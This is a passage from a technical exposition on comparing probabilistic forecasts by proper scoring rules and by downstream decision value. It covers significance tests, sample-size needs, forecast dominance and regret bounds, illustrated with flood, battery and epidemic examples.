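Sometimes the evaluator knows the task, but running it for every candidate forecast is too slow or costly. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, train a neural network to adjust a standard score until it tracks the task's results. The network applies the same increasing function $\nu$ to the forecast and the outcome, calculates the CRPS, and rescales it. Transforming both is equivalent to weighting the thresholds of the CRPS by the slope of $\nu$, so the network in effect learns which outcomes matter. If $\nu$ is strictly increasing and the rescaling is linear with a positive slope, the score remains strictly proper.

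They tested the method on a newsvendor problem in which a seafood distributor decides each month how much tuna to buy at changing prices. On test data from one part of the data set, Kendall's $\tau$ between the score and the distributor's result rose from −0.22 with the ordinary CRPS to 0.70 with the learned score. On test data from the other part, it rose from 0.51 to 0.79.

A perfect match is impossible here, because the distributor's order depends on one quantile of the forecast, while a strictly proper score responds to errors anywhere in it. Responding to all errors may be useful if the distributor's costs later change. Shahroudi and colleagues warn that the learned weights may not generalise to new conditions if the training cases are unrepresentative.

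### Who chooses the weights

One objection to all these averages is that the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give each user. A forecaster who loses under one set of weights can reasonably ask why the evaluator did not choose another.

The usual reply is that standard scores involve the same kind of choice without stating it. Anyone who ranks forecasts by accuracy assumes that false alarms and misses are equally bad. Similarly, Forbes (2012) points out in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* that the Brier and logarithmic scores implicitly reward forecasters for departing from a uniform distribution, which gives a flood a probability of one half. A rare event's usual frequency would often be a more natural baseline, and weighted scores let the evaluator use it.

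Even equal weights depend on an assumption about users' losses. The Brier score treats all cost-loss ratios equally if every user would lose the same amount $L$ in an unprotected event. If instead every user pays the same amount $C$ for protection, those with low ratios have more to lose, and equal treatment requires a weight proportional to $1/c$. Among the flood forecasters, B comes last under the Brier score, with an excess of 0.063 over the true forecast, against 0.020 for D. With the weight $1/c$, D comes last, with an excess of 0.27 against 0.10 for B.

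This also weakens one of Schneider and colleagues' criticisms. They call the logarithmic score's weights pathological because they grow without limit near 0 and 1, where one kind of error does almost no harm and a trivial policy is enough. But near $c=0$, the weighted losses are about 1 for a false alarm and $1/c$ for a miss. Those losses are reasonable for a dam operator, who needs to know whether the chance of failure is one in a thousand or one in a million.

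Another way to avoid choosing weights is to consider the user the forecast serves worst. *U-Calibration* compares a series of forecasts with a constant forecast equal to the event's observed frequency, and measures how much worse the forecasts do under the least favourable proper score whose values lie in a fixed range. If the average shortfall per occasion shrinks to zero, every user with bounded losses eventually does at least about as well with the forecasts as with the constant one. Optimising the Brier score alone cannot guarantee this.

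For yes-or-no events, checking only single-threshold decisions gives the worst shortfall to within a factor of two, so the evaluator can look for the largest gap in a Murphy diagram. If floods come in 15% of years, A's worst-served user has a threshold just above 0.08 and loses 0.07 more per year than with the constant forecast. The worst-served user loses 0.14 more with D and 0.25 more with B.

Well-calibrated forecasts also provide the guarantee, but forecasters can achieve it faster by aiming for it directly. *U-Calibration* gives a method whose expected total shortfall over $T$ occasions grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, whereas the total calibration error of any method grows at least as fast as $T^{0.528}$ in the worst case. With more than two outcomes, forecasts that are well calibrated for each outcome separately can still leave some users without the guarantee.

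The guarantee is only a minimum standard, because a forecaster who knew the long-run frequency and reported it every year would meet it perfectly.

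## Testing whether a difference in value is more than chance

The costs in the flood example are averages calculated from the true probability of a flood. A real evaluator doesn't know that probability and has only a limited record of outcomes, in which the worse forecast may have the lower average cost by chance.

### Why decision value often needs more data

Let $\delta$ be the true average difference between two forecasts' daily scores, and $s$ the standard deviation of that difference from day to day. Suppose the evaluator uses a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the days are independent, the number of days needed is about

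$$n\approx(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}\approx 7.85\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Under this formula, decision value tends to need a long record to separate two forecasts, because only the days on which they lead to different actions help. The earlier pair of battery forecasts lead to different trades on 25 days out of 365. If the better forecast earns €10 more on average on those days, with a standard deviation of €40, the evaluator needs about 133 such days, which take more than five years to collect. If the trades differed every day, 126 days would be enough. A proper score usually gives the two forecasts different scores every day.

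Rare, large losses also make the differences vary more. The warehouse owner who follows forecaster A instead of B saves 10 on each dry day but loses an extra 90 in each flood, so a few more or fewer floods can determine which forecaster looks better.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed the standard test for such differences. Their method allows almost any loss function, including asymmetric ones, so it works for decision scores as well as for statistical ones. Let $d_t$ be the first forecast's score on day $t$ minus the second's, and $\bar d$ the average over $T$ days. The test statistic is

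$$\text{DM}=\sqrt{T}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma}.$$

If the true average difference is zero and the record is long, this statistic is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Taking the difference in profit day by day removes the swings that the two forecasts share. If the daily profits from operating a battery with each forecast have a standard deviation of €50 and a correlation of 0.9, their daily difference has a standard deviation of €22. An evaluator who treated the two sets of profits as unrelated samples would need ten times as many days to reach the same standard error.

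The differences themselves may be correlated over time, for example because one forecast does better throughout a windy month. The estimate $\hat\sigma^2$ allows for this by adding covariances to the ordinary variance:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{M}w_j\,\hat\gamma_j.$$

Here $\hat\gamma_j$ is the estimated covariance between differences $j$ days apart, $M$ is the largest gap considered, and the weights $w_j$ usually shrink as the gap grows. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring days and halves with each additional day, the evaluator needs three times as many days as they would if the differences were independent.

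The choice of $M$ can change whether a difference is significant. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, compare professional forecasts of US output growth in the current quarter with a simple rule that predicts no change, over 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original test, which makes no correction for correlation at this horizon, gives a statistic of 2.79. Including covariances over roughly two years lowers it to 2.26, which is still above the usual critical value of 1.96. But estimating so many covariances from 40 observations is imprecise, and allowing for this raises the critical value to about 2.64, so the difference is no longer significant. Shin and Schor recommend the more cautious result when the tests disagree, because the standard tests produce too many false positives in their simulations of short records.

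Another approach is to group neighbouring days into blocks. The simplest version averages the differences within each block and applies an ordinary t-test to the averages. With five blocks, the output forecasts give a statistic of 2.15, below the critical value of 2.78. A *block bootstrap* instead draws whole blocks at random, with replacement, until it has a new record as long as the original, and calculates the average difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages gives an interval for the true difference. The blocks must be long enough to preserve most of the correlation, but numerous enough to show how much the average varies.

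No correction works if the correlation is too strong for the length of the record. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the test first loses power and then gives false positives. Simple benchmarks are a common cause, because their errors can persist for long periods. In their example, a constant forecast of 2% for euro-area inflation is less accurate at short horizons than a simple statistical model, but the difference is not statistically significant. A good forecast's advantage can even be harder to detect against a poor benchmark than against a nearly equal competitor. Evaluators who compare forecasts with climatology should therefore check how long the differences persist.

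The test statistic is also undefined when two forecasts lead to the same action every day, because every $d_t$ is then zero and the statistic is zero divided by zero. For models that may overlap, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a random perturbation to the statistic's numerator and denominator. The perturbation gives no information about which forecast is better, so when the actions are identical every day, the evaluator should report a tie.

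### How long the flood forecasters would need

Suppose the warehouse owner has to decide about the barrier every day, and each day has a 0.15 probability of flooding, independent of the other days. Forecaster A always reports 0.08, B always reports 0.40, and D always reports 0.01.

Since these forecasts never change, the difference between any two of them is a constant times $(y-b)$, where $y$ is 1 in a flood and 0 otherwise. The number $b$ is the *break-even frequency*, the frequency of floods at which the two forecasters would have the same average score. For a true frequency $q$, the formula for the number of days becomes

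$$n\approx 7.85\,\frac{q(1-q)}{(q-b)^2}.$$

When forecasts are compared by cost, $b$ is the cost-loss ratio if the two forecasts lead to different actions. When they are compared by Brier score, $b$ is the midpoint between the two forecasts.

| Measure | Break-even frequency, A and B | Days needed, A and B | Break-even frequency, A and D | Days needed, A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, barrier costs 10 | 0.10 | 400 | None | No number is enough |
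| Brier score | 0.24 | 124 | 0.045 | 91 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.21 | 279 | 0.034 | 74 |
| Cost, barrier costs 30 | 0.30 | 44 | None | No number is enough |
| Cost, barrier costs 5 | None | No number is enough | 0.05 | 100 |

With the original barrier, the Brier score separates A from B in less than a third of the time it takes to separate them by cost. But A has the better Brier score, while the owner does better with B. Both tests use the number of floods. The Brier test is whether the flood frequency is below 24%, and the cost test is whether it is above 10%. The cost test takes longer because 10% is closer to the true frequency of 15%.

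Proper scores sometimes need more data than costs do. If the barrier costs 30, the owner's costs separate A from B in 44 days, faster than either proper score. The Brier score can also fail to separate two forecasts, however much data there is. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.25 are equally far from a true probability of 0.15, so their expected Brier scores are the same, but they lead to different actions when the barrier costs 10. The owner's costs would separate them in about 400 days.

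The choice of proper score also affects how often a test detects a difference between forecasts. *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) compares forecasts of the average of a distribution's quantiles between two levels. In one simulation, every scoring function ranked the same forecaster ahead of a rival, but the test detected the difference in 30% of cases with one function and 62% with another. Using a score that emphasises the most important outcomes may not make differences easier to detect. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, the ordinary logarithmic score detected differences about as well as scores that emphasised the lower tail.

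Rarer disasters need much longer records. If floods were ten times rarer and did ten times as much damage, A and B would still lead to average costs of 15 and 10, but telling them apart would take about 4,640 days instead of 400.

### Measuring decisions instead of outcomes

To learn whether real people benefit from a forecast, evaluators can look at what those people do. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, in connection with a 2025 programme in which India's agriculture ministry sent forecasts of the monsoon's start to 38 million farmers.

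A randomised trial would give forecasts to some farmers and compare their incomes with those of the others. But all the farmers in a region share the same weather. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of a regional flood and no flood comes, the trial measures only the cost of precautions that nobody needed that year, however many farmers take part. Estimating the forecast's average benefit therefore requires many seasons or regions.

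Income can also be the wrong measure of a forecast's value. In an example by Aitken and colleagues, a farmer without insurance earns 100 if there is no drought and nothing if there is one. With insurance, the farmer earns 81 without a drought and 16 with one. Droughts have a probability of 10%, and the farmer's utility is the square root of income, so without a forecast the farmer doesn't insure. Suppose a forecast gives a 50% chance of drought one year in five and rules it out in the other years. The farmer insures in the risky years, which raises average utility from 9 to 9.3 but lowers average income from 90 to 89.7. In a trial that measured income, the forecast would therefore appear to do harm.

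They propose counting changed decisions instead. Their argument assumes that the forecasts are well calibrated and already include the information that farmers expect them to include. It also assumes that farmers understand the forecasts, choose what is best for themselves and almost never face a tie between two best choices. Under these assumptions, a farmer who changes a decision does so because the new choice has a higher expected payoff. The number of farmers who benefit from the forecasting system is therefore at least the expected number who change a decision after a single forecast. The published proof treats the chance that a farmer changes a decision as equal to the chance that the farmer gains from it. That is wrong for the insurance example, where the farmer changes the decision in 20% of years but gains in only 10%. The result still holds if gains are measured in expectation.

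They also prove that for any test based on payoffs, some test based on decisions has error rates no higher. The forecast can affect payoffs only through decisions, and weather and other influences add noise to the payoffs. Suppose forecasts raise the share of farmers who buy insurance from 10% to 20%, and each additional buyer gains €100 on average. The average gain over all farmers is €10. If incomes have a standard deviation of €200, detecting that gain takes about 6,300 farmers in each group, while detecting the change in purchases takes about 200. The theorem requires the evaluator to measure every affected decision perfectly, and a survey covering only insurance would not meet this requirement if forecasts also changed planting dates.

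Counting changed decisions can show that a forecast has some value, but it cannot measure how much or rank two forecasts. It also depends heavily on calibration. If the flood barrier cost 30, an owner who knew the long-run frequency would leave it in storage, while one who trusted forecaster B would put it up and pay 15 more on average. This changed decision would wrongly count as a benefit.

### When a leaderboard's winner is the wrong choice

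Many organisations choose a forecasting model from a leaderboard that ranks models by a statistical score. Kim (2026), in *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, sets out a protocol for deciding when there is enough evidence that the winner is not the best model in use. The evaluator first fixes the models, the rule that turns forecasts into actions, the payoff and a range of *frictions*, which are penalties for changing actions. A reversal then has to pass these checks in order:

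1. The evaluator can reproduce the forecasts, actions and payoffs.
2. Without friction, the leaderboard's winner also has the highest payoff.
3. With friction, another model has a higher payoff.
4. The result survives a check for ties.
5. A cautious confidence interval for the lost payoff lies entirely above zero.
6. The reversal recurs in enough repetitions or parts of the data.

The check for ties repeats the comparison with relative tolerances of 0, 0.1% and 0.5%. If the winner changes, or the leaderboard's choice is no longer clearly worse, the protocol marks the case as sensitive to ties and sends it for review. This prevents a negligible difference in rank from counting as a failure.

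One set of hourly traffic forecasts passed every check. A model that reacted quickly to new data had the best Brier score and, when switching alerts carried no penalty, the highest payoff from choosing 249 alerts. With a moderate switching penalty, a smoother model had a higher payoff in all 100 repetitions, by an average of 7.0 (95% interval 6.8 to 7.3).

Kim then applied the protocol to 362 cases from areas such as electricity demand, air quality and taxi use. In 155 of them, the leaderboard's winner was not the model with the highest payoff, but none of these cases passed all the checks. The second check removed 96, the check for ties removed 2, the confidence interval removed 32, and the requirement for repetition removed the last 25.

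Kim acknowledges that these results don't mean the leaderboard's winner was a safe choice in all 155 cases. The second check is meant to show that friction caused the reversal, so it excludes cases where the score and the payoff already disagree without friction. A user choosing a model would still want to know about those cases. The requirement for repetition is also strict. In the traffic example, the reversal appeared in all 100 of the original repetitions, but when Kim reduced the number, it never passed with 20 and always passed with 30. This sharp change suggests a fixed minimum in the protocol, so 30 is not a general guide to how much data a comparison needs.

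### What to report

Along with each forecast's average payoff, the evaluator should report how often the actions differed and an interval for the paired difference in payoff, because the averages alone don't show how strong the evidence is. The table gives both for the flood forecasters and the two battery forecasts, assuming that the observed averages equal the true ones and that the days are independent. Flood costs are in thousands of euros.

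| Comparison | Days with different actions | Average daily advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A, 400 days | 100% | 5.0 | 1.5 to 8.5 |
| A over D, 400 days | 0% | 0 | Exactly 0 |
| Better battery forecast over the other, 365 days | 7% | €0.68 | −€0.42 to €1.79 |

The last two results would both count as "no significant difference", but more data may settle the battery comparison, while it cannot separate A from D. The interval for the batteries also shows how much money is at stake, from a loss of about €150 a year to a gain of about €650.

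The evaluator should repeat the comparison for other plausible versions of the decision. For yes-or-no decisions, intervals on a plot of value against the cost-loss ratio, like those of Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, would show which users the evidence is weak for. For batteries, Hirsch and Ziel test 24 combinations of charging time, number of daily cycles and the owner's attitude to risk. The most profitable model for their most cautious owners differed from the most profitable one for owners maximising expected profit.

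Testing more settings also makes false positives more likely. With 24 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 71%. The actual chance would be different because results for similar batteries are correlated. The evaluator should still choose the main setting before looking at the outcomes, and report the results for all the others, including those that show no difference.

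## Interpreting a disagreement with a proper score

A decision score and a proper score sometimes rank two forecasts in opposite orders. The cause may be a flaw in one of the evaluations or too short a record. But sound evaluations can also disagree however long the record is, and the conditions under which they do are well understood.

### When the rankings must agree

No forecast can beat the true distribution under any proper score or in any decision. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, prove this for every loss function, provided that the competing forecasts use the same information. They also prove that whatever score the evaluator chooses, some user would do better with the lower-ranked of two incorrect forecasts. They compare this result to Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining voters' preferences.

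In their example, the outcome has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first forecast has the right mean but a standard deviation of 2, and the second has the right standard deviation but a mean of 1. One user guesses the outcome, another guesses its square, and each loses the squared error of their guess. The first user's regret is 0 with the first forecast and 1 with the second. The true average of the squared outcome is 1, but it is 4 under the first forecast and 2 under the second, so the second user's regret is 9 with the first forecast and 1 with the second.

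A forecast can also be correct without using all the relevant information. Someone who knows only that a river floods in 15% of springs, and forecasts 0.15 every year, is correct given that information. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, show that if two forecasters are both correct in this sense and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed forecaster scores at least as well on average under every strictly proper score.

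The proof applies propriety on each occasion separately. Given everything the better-informed forecaster knows, the outcome follows that forecaster's distribution $Q$. If the other forecaster reports $P$, then $S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)$. The inequality holds on every occasion, so it also holds on average. The proof requires only that the score is proper, so it also covers every decision score.

Under a strictly proper score, the better-informed forecaster does better in expectation unless the two forecasters always issue the same forecast. A decision score can still rate them equally. Holzmann and Eulert give an example in which a coin toss decides whether the outcome comes from a narrow or a wide normal distribution, and both distributions have the same quantile at one chosen level. A newspaper vendor who orders that quantile gains nothing from knowing the result of the toss.

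*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) uses five simulated forecasters to illustrate the agreement. Three issue correct forecasts, each based on more information than the last. The other two have as much information as the best of these, but one is too pessimistic and the other too optimistic. The CRPS and the logarithmic score both rank the forecasters in the order that the theory requires, while an improper score ranks the pessimist first.

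The most familiar case is forecasts for the same day at different lead times. If both are correct, Monday's forecast for Wednesday is at least as good for every user as Sunday's, because on Monday the forecaster still has all the information used on Sunday.

David Blackwell proved more generally in the early 1950s that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when adding random noise to the first could reproduce the second. *Informational Substitutes* calls this a garbling. For example, a forecaster with a reliable soil sensor is at least as useful to everyone as one whose sensor gives the wrong reading a fifth of the time. The result assumes that users interpret both sources correctly.

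### Two forecasters who know different things

Rankings can part when each forecaster knows something that the other does not. Suppose the soil around the warehouse's river is wet in half of all springs, and ice blocks the river upstream in a tenth of them, independently of the soil. The probability of a flood is then as follows:

| | No ice | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Dry soil | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wet soil | 0.2 | 0.7 |

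A forecaster who observes only the soil correctly reports 0.05 when it is dry and 0.25 when it is wet. A forecaster who observes only the ice reports 0.6 when there is ice and 0.1 when there is none. The next table gives their expected scores and the warehouse owner's average cost, with a flood loss of 100 as before.

| What the forecaster knows | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Cost, barrier costs 10 | Cost, barrier costs 30 |
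|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the long-run frequency | 0.128 | 0.423 | 10 | 15 |
| The soil | 0.118 | 0.380 | 7.5 | 15 |
| The ice | 0.105 | 0.360 | 10 | 12 |
| Both | 0.095 | 0.290 | 5.5 | 12 |

Adding information never makes any column worse, although it sometimes leaves the cost unchanged. The soil and ice forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but each knows something the other doesn't. Both proper scores rank the ice forecaster first, yet an owner whose barrier costs 10 pays less by following the soil forecaster, and more data would not remove this disagreement.

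For calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no event, a short calculation gives the exact condition for one to be at least as good as another for everyone. When the forecast probability is $p$, protection saves the user an expected $L(p-c)$ if $p$ is above the cost-loss ratio $c$, and the user does not protect otherwise. The average saving compared with never protecting is therefore

$$L\times\text{average of }\max(p-c,\,0).$$

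One forecast *dominates* another if this average is at least as large for every $c$. The soil forecaster gives the larger saving for ratios between 0.05 and 0.1625, and the ice forecaster for ratios between 0.1625 and 0.6, so neither dominates.

*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2018) proves a corresponding result for forecasts of any average. If both forecasts are calibrated, one dominates the other exactly when the average of every convex function of the forecast is at least as large, which means that its values are more spread out. Spread is good here because a calibrated forecast can vary only by distinguishing occasions that really differ.

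Their result shows that nested information is sufficient but not necessary for dominance. In one of their examples, the outcome is the sum of four independent influences with the same distribution and a mean of zero. A forecaster who knows the first two dominates one who knows only the third, although neither knows everything the other does.

An evaluator cannot establish dominance from a single score. Ehrendorfer and Murphy (1988) studied when one weather forecasting system is at least as good as another for all users, a relation they call sufficiency. They found that greater accuracy, such as a lower mean squared error, generally cannot establish sufficiency unless the better system's accuracy exceeds a fairly high critical value. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* examines the gap between accuracy and value for an orchard grower who chooses among three actions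 in three kinds of frost weather.

### When the models are wrong

Patton (2020), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that all proper scores give the same ranking if the information is nested, the models are correct and their parameters contain no estimation error. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the score, and in practice forecasters seldom have a correct model.

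Patton's examples compare forecasts of averages under different losses, all of which reward forecasters for reporting the average they actually expect. In one example, both models are wrong and neither has any estimation error. The first model repeats the latest value of a series, and the second averages the latest two. The first does better under squared error, but the second does better under losses that give much more weight to errors at high or low values. Estimation error can also reverse the ranking. A correct model with five lags, estimated from only 36 months of data, beats a simpler model under squared error but loses to it under more lopsided losses.

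Even common proper scores can rank forecasts with simple errors differently. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) compares two normal forecasts of a standard normal outcome, one too wide and the other too narrow by the same factor. If the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, the logarithmic score ranks the wide forecast first and the CRPS ranks the narrow one first. The spherical score, which is also strictly proper, rates them equally.

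Users would disagree in the same way. A vendor whose best order is the 0.9 quantile does better with the narrow forecast, which has an expected quantile score of 0.22 against 0.26 for the wide one. At the 0.99 quantile, the wide forecast does better, with 0.05 against 0.07. The second vendor needs the extra width because they want to run out very rarely, but it would make the first vendor pay for too many unsold copies.

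### What a good score guarantees about decisions

A nearly perfect logarithmic score limits the regret in every decision with bounded losses, but a perfect result in one decision does not guarantee a good result in any other.

To prove the first statement, suppose all losses lie in an interval of length $R$. Let $P$ be the forecast and $Q$ the true distribution. Adding and subtracting expected losses under $P$ splits the regret into three parts:

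$$\begin{aligned}\text{regret}={}&\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(a_P,Y)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(a_P,Y)]\big)\\&+\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(a_P,Y)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(a_Q,Y)]\big)\\&+\big(\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(a_Q,Y)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(a_Q,Y)]\big).\end{aligned}$$

The middle line is never positive, because $a_P$ is the best action under $P$. Each of the other lines compares the expected loss of one fixed action under the two distributions. Let $\text{TV}(P,Q)$, the *total variation distance*, be the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. If $m$ is the lower end of the interval, then for any action $a$

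$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(a,Y)]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(a,Y)]=\int_0^R\big[Q(\ell(a,Y)>m+t)-P(\ell(a,Y)>m+t)\big]dt\le R\,\text{TV}(P,Q).$$

The same limit applies with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged, so the regret is at most $2R\,\text{TV}(P,Q)$.

*Pinsker's inequality* connects this distance to the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(Q\|P)$, which is the amount by which the forecast's expected logarithmic score exceeds that of the truth. For a yes-or-no event with forecast probability $p$ and true probability $q$, it follows from the average over cost-loss ratios. The logarithmic score gives each ratio $c$ a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$, which is at least 4, so the excess is at least $4\times(p-q)^2/2=2(p-q)^2$. With more outcomes, take the event on which $P$ and $Q$ differ most. Merging all outcomes into that event and its opposite cannot increase the divergence, so $\text{KL}(Q\|P)\ge 2\,\text{TV}(P,Q)^2$. Therefore

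$$\text{regret}\le R\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(Q\|P)}.$$

Regret has a much tighter limit in a cost-loss decision. It arises only when the threshold $C/L$ lies between $p$ and $q$, so its size, $L\,|q-C/L|$, cannot exceed $L\,|p-q|$, the loss times the error in the probability. The excess in the expected Brier score is $(p-q)^2$, so a nearly perfect Brier score also limits regret for every cost-loss user.

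For the three flood forecasters and a barrier that costs 10, the limits are:

| Forecaster | Limit from the logarithmic score | Limit from the probability error | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.08) | 23 | 7 | 5 |
| B (0.40) | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| D (0.01) | 74 | 14 | 5 |

The limits describe the worst case for any user with the same range of losses, so a forecast with higher limits can still lead to less actual regret. Both of B's limits are higher than A's, but B leads to no regret here because its large error happens not to cross this owner's threshold.

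Low regret for one owner does not put a similar limit on the logarithmic score. A forecaster who predicted a flood with probability 1 every spring would also give this owner zero regret, but would have an infinite logarithmic score after the first dry spring. The same forecasts would cost an owner with a more expensive barrier a great deal.

The guarantee is weak in practice. When losses range over 100, it limits regret to 5 only if the divergence is at most 0.00125 nats, which few real forecasts achieve. An evaluator also can't observe the divergence, because a forecast's average logarithmic score includes the unavoidable uncertainty of the outcomes, which cancels only when one forecast's score is subtracted from another's.

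The limit is even weaker for a day of electricity prices. If the hours are independent and each contributes a divergence of 0.01, the total over 24 hours is 0.24, and the limit is 69% of the full range of losses. An evaluator can tighten the limit by considering only the quantities that the loss depends on. If the owner's profit depends on a single price spread, the proof also works with the forecast and true distributions of that spread. In the earlier example of three forecasts with equal spreads, this gives a limit of zero, although their joint distributions differ by at least 0.40 nats.

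### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

An evaluator who finds that the two rankings conflict can work through the possible causes, starting with those that would make the conflict meaningless.

1. **Check the decision rule.** Distort a correct forecast on simulated outcomes and see whether the measured value rises. Confirm that the evaluator reports the same quantity that the user optimises, and that both evaluations cover the same occasions.
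2. **Rule out chance.** Calculate an interval for the paired difference in each measure. If either interval includes zero, the data do not yet establish a conflict.
3. **Count the different actions.** If there are none, the decision ranks neither forecast above the other, and only the proper score separates them.
4. **Exchange parts of the forecasts.** On the days when the actions differ, give one forecast the other's means, then its spreads, then its dependence, and note which exchange changes the action.
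5. **Score that part separately.** If the price spread between two hours determines the action, calculate the CRPS for that spread.
6. **Recalibrate both forecasts on earlier data and repeat the comparison.** If the conflict disappears, systematic errors in the probabilities probably caused it. If it remains, the forecasters may be using different information.

Given enough data, the first two steps reveal no problem with either the soil or the ice forecaster. If a barrier costs 10, the two forecasters lead to different actions only when the soil is dry. In the 45% of springs with dry soil and no ice, following the soil forecaster saves the owner 10. In the 5% with dry soil and ice, it costs the owner an extra 40 on average, so the net saving is 2.5 a year.

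The ice forecaster's better Brier score comes entirely from the springs with ice, when the soil forecaster reports at most 0.25 although the true probability is 0.5 or 0.7. In the half of those springs when the soil is wet, the Brier score penalises the soil forecaster for an error that costs this owner nothing, because the owner puts up the barrier on either forecast.

Both forecasts are already calibrated, so recalibrating them would change nothing. This suggests that they draw on different information, and a user can often do better by combining such forecasts than by choosing between them. Here the simple average of the two probabilities is below 0.1 only when the soil is dry and there is no ice. An owner who acts on the average pays 5.5 a year, the same as with full information. The average also has a better Brier score, 0.103, than either forecast.

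For yes-or-no events, a Murphy diagram shows how far a ranking of forecasts depends on the choice of score. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) gives formal tests of whether a benchmark does at least as well as its competitor under every suitable loss. Failing to reject that hypothesis does not prove it, particularly with a short record.

### Which evaluation should decide

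Once the evaluator has ruled out errors and chance, they have to choose between the proper score and decision value. Some researchers would base everything on the application, including how they build the forecast. Elmachtoub and Grigas's "smart predict, then optimize" method (2022) trains a model on the regret from its decisions. That regret is hard to minimise because it jumps when the action changes, so they replace it with a smoother upper bound.

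Patton's work on wrong models supports this approach. When a model cannot represent the truth, its best parameters depend on the loss. In one example, the outcome is the square of a predictor plus noise, but the forecaster fits a straight line. The best slope is 2 under squared error, 1 under a loss with more weight at the low end, and 4 under a loss with more weight at the high end. Each line fits best in the region that its users care about. Patton therefore recommends that anyone who commissions forecasts announce the exact loss function in advance.

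Patton also notes, however, that training with the user's own loss can produce less precise parameter estimates than a more efficient method, and that with limited data the less precise model may perform worse even under the loss it was trained on. The larger risk is that the user's decision changes. If the price of the barrier rose to 30, the soil forecaster would be the wrong choice for the owner who chose it when the barrier was cheap.

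The case for a general strictly proper score rests on this risk. Hirsch and Ziel think it is reasonable to expect that a forecast with a good score will also perform well across a range of decisions. The regret limit supports this expectation when forecasts are nearly perfect. For ordinary forecasts it is not guaranteed, because Diebold and colleagues proved that no score can rank them correctly for every user.

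Evaluators also have to choose a score. Du argues for always reporting the logarithmic score, because it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. The CRPS can favor a forecast that gave the outcome zero probability. Suppose one forecast gives equal probabilities to prices of €40 and €60, another does the same for €50 and €80, and the price turns out to be €50. The first forecast gets the better CRPS (€5 against €7.50, where lower is better), although only the second gave €50 any probability.

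But a buyer who had to name a single price, and was penalized by its squared error, would have named €50 with the first forecast and €65 with the second. The CRPS gives that buyer the more useful ranking. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that evaluators must choose a proper score that suits the application, so the choice of a general score still depends partly on the decision.

Because no universal ranking of forecasts exists, Diebold and colleagues instead test whether each forecast is correct. For each forecast, they take the probability it assigned to values at or below the observed outcome. If the forecasts are correct, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the outcome should fall in the top tenth of the forecast distribution one time in ten. For forecasts one step ahead, the probabilities should also be independent over time. Departures from this pattern can show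 what is wrong with a forecast. But the test, like counting VaR exceedances, does not measure how much a forecaster knows.

Many evaluators would use both measures. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, describes a middle position in which scoring rules are designed to match particular decision problems. Hirsch and Ziel report statistical and economic results side by side and place more confidence in a model that leads on both. They also suggest checking which parts of the distribution affected past decisions and improving those first.

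Using both decision value and a proper score does not settle a conflict between them. A weighted total can hide the conflict, and Patton warns that averaging several measures may mask a forecast's real advantage under the one loss that matters. The evaluator should therefore decide which measure takes priority before seeing the results.

A user choosing between finished forecasts for a stable decision has better reason to put the decision score first, because it measures what the user will gain or lose. The proper score can then separate forecasts that lead to the same actions or differ too little in value to matter. Under this rule, the warehouse owner with the original barrier would choose B over A, and A over D. A weather service, or a company that expects to replace its equipment, has better reason to put the proper score first and use a few typical decisions to check for expensive weaknesses.

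## Three evaluations examined step by step

Three recent studies compare real forecasts by simulating what a user would have done with them. Hirsch and Ziel simulate battery trading, Raeth and Ludwig simulate weather-dependent decisions, and *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) simulates dividing a scarce medical resource among US states.

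| | Batteries | Weather | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Seven models of the next day's 24 hourly prices | A physics-based model and a machine-learning model, with 50 simulations each | Up to ten models of COVID-19 hospital admissions two weeks ahead |
| Outcomes | German day-ahead prices, 27 December 2018 to 31 December 2023 | European temperatures and wind speeds in 2021 | Admissions by state in the winter of 2021–22 |
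| Decision | When to charge and discharge | Whether to protect against frost or heat; how much wind power to promise | How many of 15,000 units to send to each state |
| Main general score | CRPS and multivariate scores | CRPS | Weighted interval score |

### Batteries: profit and broken risk limits

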